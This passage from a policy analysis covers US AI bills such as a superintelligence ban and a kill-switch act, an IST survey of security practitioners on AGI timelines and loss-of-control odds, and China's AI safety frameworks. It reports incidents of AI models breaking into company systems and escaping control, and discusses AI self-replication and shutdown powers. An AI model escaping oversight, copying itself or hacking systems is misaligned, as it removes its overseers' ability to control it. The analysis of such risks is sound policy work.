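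Sanders may not consider this a defect, because he wants to pause advanced AI anyway. But a ban on today's leading models goes much further than a ban on superintelligence, and a member could easily support one without the other. Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, although Casar has cited the bill as a model for banning recursive self-improvement.

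The penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. He also said that "scientists have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. That overstates their agreement, since researchers in the large survey that Bengio cites were divided over whether the chance was as high as 10%.

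Some people in the industry support the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Either belief is a reason to support a ban, so the endorsements don't show that these employees agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the kill switch, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

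On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a much milder bill (described in Common Dreams). The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 compare as follows.

| Bill | Sponsors | Announced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess advanced AI |
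| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Require a working off switch and let the government order its use |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | 3 September 2026 | Have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 3 September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and its precursors, pause advanced AI, create a department |

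The bills on evaluation, guidelines and emergency powers all have Republican sponsors, but the bill to ban companies from building more capable AI has none.

### Letters about China

Members of Congress who were worried about AI called for diplomacy with China before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September. A group of House members published a letter on 18 September, in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). On 23 September Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier AI. Their letter, excerpted in Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, argued that "safety incidents" had shown the threat to national and international infrastructure. The senators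 wanted human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verifying that each side kept its word. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), all 17 were Democrats, and they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. That same week Trump told Americans that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

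Also on 23 September, Khanna held what Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP called a "first-of-its-kind virtual hearing" on a US-China agreement to pace AI development and deal with loss of control and misalignment. The Republican majority decides what official hearings the committee holds, so this was probably closer to a public meeting with expert speakers. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reported testimony by Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI. She cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises, and urged companies to govern AI throughout its lifecycle.

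Khanna then wrote to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading AI developers (IANS, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, 2026). He asked for their plans and timelines for AGI or superintelligence, and whether they were developing systems that could improve themselves. He also asked about kill switches and testing before release, and whether they would admit independent inspectors. He had earlier invited the companies to join American laboratories in slowing down until safeguards caught up, but they had not replied by his deadline of 22 September. Khanna has no power to make them answer. A Chinese executive would also be taking a risk by promising him inspections, since the same letter accused the executive's company of involvement in human rights abuses.

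Khanna's letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had better prospects. He requested one formal assessment of America's ability to respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and another of how Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment. The second would be very useful to an American negotiator. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they have a selfish reason to keep an agreement, but if they don't, the negotiator would have to rely much more on inspections.

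Khanna told the Chinese companies that neither country wins "if humans lose control of this technology". His predecessor had described AGI as something China must not be allowed to dominate. The difference may reflect the two men more than a change in the party's views, since Khanna represents Silicon Valley and hears from AI researchers more than most members do. The committee's Republicans did not follow him. On 20 November its chairman, John Moolenaar, and another Republican chairman published the House Select Committee on China's report *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The danger in that title is dependence on a rival's products, which would exist even if AI stopped improving.

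### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. In September, Sanders said of AI, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Many did, but they often talked about job losses, electricity bills near data centres or children's use of chatbots. Transformer, an AI policy publication, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The new majority therefore has no clear mandate to act on extinction risk. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, which may make members less afraid of voting against the companies.

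None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The only provision on AGI that Congress has enacted is the one that created the Pentagon's steering committee in 2025.

Casar has already narrowed his aims. In early November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" covering only RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The bill will probably need Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats can't override a presidential veto by themselves.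 Sanders has kept the larger goal, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban.

### What moved members most

Coxon can't have inspired the two most discussed bills, because both came before his post. Lieu and Moran introduced the kill-switch bill in July, and Sanders and Casar announced the ban five days before he posted. His warning did reach members whom the summer's incidents had not, but most of them responded with statements on social media, which are easy to make eight weeks before an election, especially when voters are worried and the House is about to go home.

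The incidents probably had more effect on members' formal letters and bills. Lieu cited them in support of his bill, the 17 senators cited them in support of an agreement with China, and Sanders and Casar listed hacking among the traits they would ban. It helped that members could act on the incidents without having a view on extinction, since an AI system that breaks into a company's computers is a problem even for someone who thinks Coxon is wrong. Still, Lieu had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier and had a draft of his bill ready before the news broke, so in his case the incidents mostly added urgency and an example.

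The election will probably matter more to what becomes law, even if it changed few minds. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender in September that AI should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". His party can now schedule the hearings and votes that it accused Johnson of neglecting. Jeffries could start with the select committee, which the House can create on its own, without Republican votes or the president's signature.

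## What US national security practitioners believe

Unlike the members of Congress who reacted to Jacob Coxon's warning eight weeks before an election, people who work on national security in government don't have to face voters, but they seldom say publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is. On 2 September 2026, six days before Coxon's post, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, published the results of a confidential survey in which 111 practitioners and outside experts gave numerical estimates. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe the findings in *AI and the Future of National Security* and write that they know of no earlier public data on how this community sees the risks of AI.

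### Who answered

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded this survey. It had also funded a meeting on AGI in the US Capitol a year earlier. IST sent 350 invitations, mostly through its professional networks, and asked participants to suggest other people (snowball sampling). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people finished the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered each of them $150.

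Of the 111 respondents, 87% had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 17%, or about 16 people, in Congress or one of its support agencies. IST gives no separate results for people still in government, so the survey can't show whether current officials are more or less worried than former ones.

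These respondents know far more about AI than most of their colleagues. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their job. Their answers are therefore better informed, but a poor guide to what a typical colonel or diplomat thinks.

In a foreword, a retired general and IST's chief executive wrote that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If a fifth of all practitioners were very worried about AI, and they were three times as likely as the others to accept an invitation, they would make up about 43% of respondents even if IST had invited 3,500 people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do warn, in discussing the survey's limits, that it probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue.

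### AGI by 2032

IST defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses people in all of them. The AGI definition is demanding, since a system that fell short in a single domain wouldn't qualify. The main forecasts were as follows.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
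| When will superintelligence follow? | Median best guess 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents chose at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority chose less than 1% |
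| How high a chance of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% chose less than 1%; 26% chose 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to choose |

The median respondent expects AGI during the next presidential term. Few respondents could set AGI aside on the grounds that it is decades away, as Obama's officials did in 2016.

Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI arriving. The median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). But 17 people gave their dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than the 50% year. IST reasonably kept only their middle date. These errors suggest that about one respondent in seven had trouble expressing uncertainty in numbers, so the other probabilities should be treated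 with caution too.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. The agreement would be more impressive if the two groups had formed their views independently, but people who work on AI policy have probably read the forecasts. Several respondents said their own dates had moved closer in recent months.

### A one-in-three chance of losing control

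In the survey report, the median probability respondents gave that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release misreported this, saying that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". A median of 33% means that about half of the respondents gave a higher probability and about half a lower one. It doesn't show how many expected the event, meaning they thought it more likely than not. A quarter of respondents gave 75% or more, so between a quarter and a half expected it.

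*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median respondent put the chance of this at about one in three.

Respondents also disagreed more than the median shows. Their answers clustered at both ends of the scale, so few put the chance of losing control near the median of one in three. A quarter think loss of control is likely, another quarter put it at 15% or less, and very few think it negligible. About 87% put it at 10% or more. DiMolfetta's headline, which said "dozens" of current and former officials gave estimates at that level, if anything understated the result.

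IST's press release describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", so escapes like those of July and August would not count. The ten-year period ends in 2036, four years after the median date for AGI. Respondents therefore seem to think either that control could fail soon after AGI arrives or that less capable systems could also escape control.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the ones about mass death. Someone who gave a 33% chance of losing control by 2036, but less than 5% for a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050, must think that at most about 15% of such losses of control would lead to a catastrophe that large by 2050. If they also put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, they must think that at most about 3% would lead to extinction in that time. Bengio, who thinks an uncontrolled system would have reasons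 to eliminate people, would find these percentages surprisingly low.

One possible explanation for the gap is that many respondents picture loss of control as something other than a violent takeover. In the open comments, several described human oversight gradually wearing away, as institutions lost track of what they had handed over to AI and forgot how to do it themselves. A permanent loss of oversight could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition even if it killed nobody. IST asked only about extinction, so its figures probably understate how much existential risk the respondents see.

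The question format may also have affected the answers. Respondents could type in any number for loss of control, but for catastrophe and extinction they chose from a list of ranges, several of them below 10%. Such a list can make low answers seem normal. IST could have tested for this effect by swapping the formats for half of the respondents.

These practitioners seem less worried about extinction than the machine-learning researchers in the large survey that Bengio cites. The comparison is rough because those researchers were judging outcomes "as bad as" extinction, which include more than extinction itself.

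### The 61 percent

IST named its wider project the AI Risk Barometer, partly after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. IST similarly wanted to measure both the risk that practitioners see from AI and the risk they would accept. The project's most quoted result is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable.

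Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) chose a higher range for the risk than for their own limit, 9 (16%) chose the same range, and 22 (39%) chose a lower one. The first two groups together make up the 61%.

Nine of the 56 respondents chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, so their answers don't show which is higher. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" both times might think the risk is 1.5% and the limit 4%, or the reverse. Among the rest, 25 put the risk above their limit and 22 put it below. According to two headings in the survey report, "most" respondents put the risk above their own limit, but the 25 who did are 45% of the 56.

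The other 55 people, who skipped a question or said they were too uncertain, matter even more. If none of them would have put the risk above their limit, the share of the whole sample above it could be as low as 23%. If all of them and the nine would have, it would be 80%. People with strong opinions are probably more willing to give two definite answers, but their opinion could be either that AI is dangerous or that the danger is hype.

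Respondents can also see more risk than they would accept without being very alarmed. Of those who answered the question about limits, 35% set theirs below 1%, so someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% could be counted as over their limit, along with someone who puts it at 50%. The result therefore partly measures how little risk people will tolerate, not only how much they see.

These answers also don't show that respondents want to slow down. The limit they gave was for the risk worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI leadership, whereas their estimate covered any catastrophe that AI causes, including one that begins in China or with a terrorist group. A respondent might put the risk above an acceptable level and still believe that a fast American programme is the best way to reduce it. When IST asked directly about speed and safety, 32% favoured safety, 29% favoured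 speed and 38% chose a balance. The foreword describes this as a preference "already tilted toward caution", but the gap between safety and speed is only about three people.

About 25 people with long experience of national security indicated in confidence that the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people is higher than society should accept. The public would want to know this, even if nearly as many of their colleagues disagreed.

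### Misuse comes first

IST also asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Of the respondents, 72% put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top of a list, but this probably doesn't explain a 21-point lead.

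The White House's AI Action Plan has a similar ranking but doesn't discuss the gradual handover of human agency. A practitioner can put misuse first and still, without contradiction, see a sizeable chance of losing control of AI, since hackers are already using AI and an attack next month is easier to plan for than a loss of control in 2036.

Respondents were least divided on nuclear weapons. Almost all (96%) agreed that only people should decide to use them, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command and communications systems. A smaller majority, 56%, wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous action without human authorisation. When asked about arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% thought the United States should pursue them and 10% were opposed. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the ways to reduce catastrophic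 risk. They rated model testing highest, with 74% giving it a four or five out of five.

Respondents also chose which kind of AI they would prioritise, based on how autonomous and general it was. Only 10% picked highly autonomous, general-purpose systems. The largest AI companies are trying to build such systems, and the Pentagon is competing with other buyers to use them.

### Comments on the government's readiness

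The answers to IST's open questions are more vivid than the percentages, but the questions were optional, so it is harder to tell how many people shared a view. Respondents who wrote about loss of control often complained that the government has no way to act on a warning. One described "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use".

Suppose an intelligence analyst found signs that an AI model had copied itself onto servers its developer didn't know about. Respondents thought nobody had settled whom she should tell, how much evidence that person would require, or who could order the servers switched off. The kill switch bill that Lieu and Moran introduced a week after the survey closed would give the secretary of homeland security the power to order such a shutdown.

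Respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. A separate group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident that operators could. Just under half thought it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system, which implies that better engineering could help.

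Respondents also commonly complained that the government depends on the AI industry for its knowledge of AI. They said that too few senior officials have technical expertise and that agencies can't test advanced systems independently. In their view, the government therefore has to believe what companies tell it, and the companies can steer policy towards their own interests. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated the government's inability to check developers' claims as one of the survey's main findings. The vacancies in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI fit this account.

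Respondents disagreed about which mistake the dependence causes. Some thought that officials had believed the industry's hype and that current models fail badly in military and intelligence work. Others thought officials were badly underestimating the speed of progress, and one wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Each group could be right about different tasks. An agency could find out which by running its own tests, so both groups have a reason to support more testing.

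A vocal minority objected to the term AGI itself. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Others suspected companies of defining AGI in whatever way would attract investment. Participants at the Capitol meeting in 2025 had also found the term too ambiguous. People can object to the term and still be concerned about AI. One respondent, whose comment IST groups with these objections, complained that people are overestimating the gains from current AI and "vastly underestimating the risks". The objection makes the median date of 2032 harder to interpret, because some of the people who gave a date may have thought the question was a poor one.

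### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Earlier surveys of local elected officials in the US used a better sampling method. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They asked the officials how AI would affect communities and the country, and which regulations they would support.

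Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves. Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about six points by chance, so opinion almost certainly changed. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the obvious explanation, though the survey can't separate its effect from that of other events that year.

The officials' view of AI's long-run effects, up to the year 2100, also turned negative in the second wave. Hatz and colleagues tested whether a prompt about children who will be alive in 2100 would change the answers, and found no significant effect. This is mildly discouraging if you hope that reminding politicians of future generations will make them take long-term risks more seriously, though a sentence in a questionnaire is a very weak reminder.

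Hatz and colleagues didn't ask about AGI, loss of control or extinction. An official who favoured regulation in 2023 could have been thinking about facial recognition, fake videos or job losses. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For mental health, for example, the summary gives 63% and the results section gives 49%. The change in support for regulation is large enough to hold despite some inconsistencies, but smaller differences in the data are less reliable.

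Local officials have little say over frontier AI, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that policy-makers' opinions can change a lot in a year, even when their expertise and responsibilities stay the same.

### The limits of elite surveys

Powerful people are harder to survey than the general public because they are few, busy and often forbidden to talk. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the survey's authors, as saying that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past, so IST deserves some credit for reaching it.

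IST also had no way to check whether its sample was representative, because nobody has a list of national security practitioners. YouGov's 2023 poll of British MPs had about as many respondents, but a pollster can compare a sample of MPs with all 650 members of the Commons by party, age and region. The usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would be misleading for IST's survey.

A confidential survey can reveal views that public documents don't mention. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had served in that department, and most respondents overall saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI. A foreign government that read only the Pentagon's strategy would underestimate how many Americans in this field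 worry about misaligned AI.

The respondents' private views have had no visible effect on that strategy, and a questionnaire can't show why. Some of them have left government. Others may have argued for caution and lost, or may think that the chance of losing control is high but that China would build the same systems anyway. IST also didn't ask what they would give up to reduce the risk. Respondents could choose "less than 1%" on a form without giving anything up, but an official who acted on that limit might have to delay a weapon that soldiers were asking for.

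Most policy-makers will learn about the survey through summaries, which have tended to make the respondents sound more alarmed than they were. The mistaken versions of the 33% and 61% results are two examples. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured regulatory standards of some kind, and only 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The press release says that 93% of respondents favoured "mandatory regulations" on cybersecurity risks. In a group of about 25 respondents, 33% thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons, and another 37% expected it to within two to three years. At the launch, a biosecurity expert said that 70% of respondents thought it already did.

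The answers also became outdated quickly, because IST stopped collecting them on 15 July, six days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the summer's incidents would certainly have influenced the results, and called the findings a baseline. If IST asks the same people the same questions again, the change in their answers will be better evidence than either set alone, because the bias towards people who already cared about AI would affect both rounds similarly.

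## China

In September 2026, Ro Khanna asked America's director of national intelligence how Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understand catastrophic risks from AI. Nobody appears to have published a confidential survey of Chinese officials comparable to IST's, so outsiders rely mainly on official texts. Some of these describe AI seizing control from people more bluntly than anything Donald Trump's White House has published. But the bluntest come from a committee that writes technical standards, while the orders that ministries must carry out are mostly about growth.

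### From "robot alienation" to self-improving AI

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The plan doesn't mention AGI, but it presents as a goal, rather than a danger, research on combined human-machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

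China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan came closest to addressing misaligned AI when it proposed studying "robot alienation" with other countries. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, is also the standard translation of Marx's term. The plan didn't explain the phrase, which may refer to robots that turn against their makers or only to people estranged from their work. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also created an implementation office in the science ministry and set 2025 as the date by which China should be able to assess and control AI's security risks.

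Senior leaders began to mention general AI in 2023. That April the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top officials, called for attention to developing it and preventing risks. In October Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes AI safety, reports that one of the country's top seven officials warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 about unrestrained competition in AI.

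TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, was more specific. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The framework puts this under ethical risks, below discrimination and changing views on fertility, and gives no date except "in the future". The mention of self-awareness is unfortunate, because officials who wait for signs of it could miss the danger. Bengio's argument that AI could come to resist people doesn't require AI to be conscious.

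In September 2025, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework added a principle of preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the drafters as saying that nobody can rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, which would create risks of AI "vying with humanity for control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could "threaten human survival and development". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the proposed remedies, which include human control at critical stages and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. As with the British and American kill switches, the order to use these could come too late. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* adds that the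 committee began to grade AI risks on five levels, the highest being "extremely serious".

The newest version of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, appeared on 14 September 2026. It says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. Britain's AI Security Institute was more hesitant on this point when it wrote to Andy Burnham two months later. The framework came out six days after Jacob Coxon posted his warning, but it runs to about 130 pages in two languages, so most of it must predate his post.

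None of the three versions gives a probability. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, has made one of the few official-sounding judgements of likelihood. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT's report of November 2025 ranked AGI-related loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots higher. This ranking gives severity strangely little weight. If the chance of AI killing everyone in China were only one in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1.4 million lives, which no data leak could match. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring.

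The government's economic documents set more exact targets. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), usually called the "AI+" opinions, calls for more than 70% of users to adopt new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for carrying out AI+ in full and strengthening AI governance, including laws and ethical guidelines.

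China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at its main AI conference in Shanghai. In it, China asks countries to assess risks, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Much of the plan also covers infrastructure and access to AI for poorer countries.

These texts carry very different authority.

| Text | Who issued it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | State Council | National policy for ministries and provinces |
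| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Chinese government, announced by Xi | Diplomatic proposal |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | TC260, guided by the internet regulator | Voluntary, but a basis for standards |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Chinese government | Diplomatic proposal |
| AI+ opinions (2025) | State Council | National policy for ministries and provinces |

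The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is behind the frameworks, is the country's most powerful AI regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC named its data and technology centre among the bodies that helped to write version 3.0. The CAC's backing makes the committee more important than its voluntary guidance suggests, though the committee can't commit Xi or the State Council to anything.

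### What "safety" and "control" mean in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) calls TC260's 2024 rules for generative AI "security requirements". The translation of the later national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), uses "safety requirements". The main risks in the 2024 rules include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which an English reader might not expect from either term, taking the first to be about hackers and the second about dangerous models.

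TC260 also counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software among AI's "inherent safety risks". The term "AI safety" therefore appears in Chinese documents far more often than concern about misaligned AI does.

"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous. The State Council wanted AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in 2017, and officials have repeated the phrase ever since. In Chinese technology policy, the word often means that foreign suppliers can't tamper with a product or cut it off. So a controllable model might be one that obeys its operators, or one that runs on Chinese chips.

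The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), finds no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The paper distinguishes between a machine that stops working as intended and people losing their ability to operate and manage it. TC260's official English translation of the first framework uses "loss of control" in the former sense, for systems in finance, energy or transport that fail after an attack or improper use. The framework puts the danger of AI seizing power under a different heading, AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future".

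Jiang reports that in version 2.0, TC260 also applied "loss of control" to knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. The concern is that terrorists could acquire this knowledge through AI, which is misuse. The narrower definition from Bengio, Clare and colleagues would cover neither this case nor the failed power grid.

The usual Chinese phrase for existential risk, *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally means "survival risk" and is much harder to misread. Hong used the same word for survival when he explained version 2.0 of the framework, but he was commenting as an outside expert, and readers of a translated article can easily mistake such commentary for government policy.

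### AI accidents and legal duties

The party leadership and the State Council revised China's national emergency plan in February 2025, and it now mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In September 2025, TC260 added guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, according to AI Safety in China. Chinese officials would therefore have some instructions to consult if a model escaped, whereas IST's respondents thought American officials lacked such instructions.

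These measures have created few binding duties for developers. TC260's guidelines are voluntary, and the recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but gives developers no new obligations. In 2023 the State Council announced plans for a general AI law, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law with a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. He concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether a general law is needed.

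The Chinese state can usually stop a company when it wants to. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading began. But in an AI emergency, officials would also need to know what evidence justified a shutdown and who could order it. Zhou's proposal would settle both in advance.

Courts put some pressure on AI companies after an accident. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous, and the standard for robots is stricter. This liability should encourage companies to test their agents, but it does much less to prevent extinction because no one would survive to sue.

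The translators of the 2025 national standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is now writing more concrete rules for AI agents, meant to keep decisions with the user.

### Do China's leaders believe it?

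Wasil and Durgin made an early attempt to compare what Americans and Chinese say about extreme risks. They searched for the Chinese term for general AI, then for words such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected public statements that acknowledged these risks. They found people in both countries who worried about an intelligence explosion or about AI escaping control. For example, scientists at Peking University wrote that after an intelligence explosion "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

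This method would have found worried people in both countries even if nearly every official dismissed their concerns, and Wasil and Durgin say they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely the risks are. The American quotations include some from eight senators and a member of the House, whereas the Chinese warnings about extinction come from academics. The closest thing to an official Chinese warning was TC260's request that companies be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

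Wasil and Durgin noted that China had announced no formal AI safety institute, but by February 2025 Chinese institutions had launched a network that they present as the counterpart of the British and American institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

There is now better evidence that at least part of the Chinese government takes extreme risk seriously. TC260's warnings have become more specific with each version, and the committee seems to write them mainly for Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer point out that it released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN meetings the following week. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, the committee had also drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records that the regulator itself flagged loss of control in September 2026. A doctoral student at the Central Party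 School, which trains the party's officials, has even published a plan for preventing an AI "Chernobyl" (Weng, 2025, *从二阶防控到四阶规避*). A student's article isn't policy, but it suggests the subject is respectable there.

It is harder to tell whether more senior officials share this concern. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of AI risks to "even human survival". The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. China's minister of state security has called for stronger AI security, but Chinese authorities also regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a threat to national security. The minister's call could therefore reflect fear of what Americans might do with AI rather than worry that a Chinese model would escape.

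Some Chinese scholars describe the language of risk as a diplomatic tool. In another paper, Tsinghua CISS observes that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling those risks. China's own slogan, that AI safety is "a global public good", challenges Western dominance. The official English translations of TC260's frameworks fit this reading, since Chinese companies don't need a translation.

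Sheehan and Singer find that the wish to control political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The 2024 rules for generative AI required companies to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. The same rules called only for caution with models that can copy themselves.

A government can want to censor chatbots and also fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer write that the Chinese Communist Party worries about AI escaping human "and therefore the party's" control. This is probably the most useful point for a foreign negotiator, because a party that tolerates no rival at home has a selfish reason to fear AI it can't control, whether or not its leaders care about humanity's long-term future.

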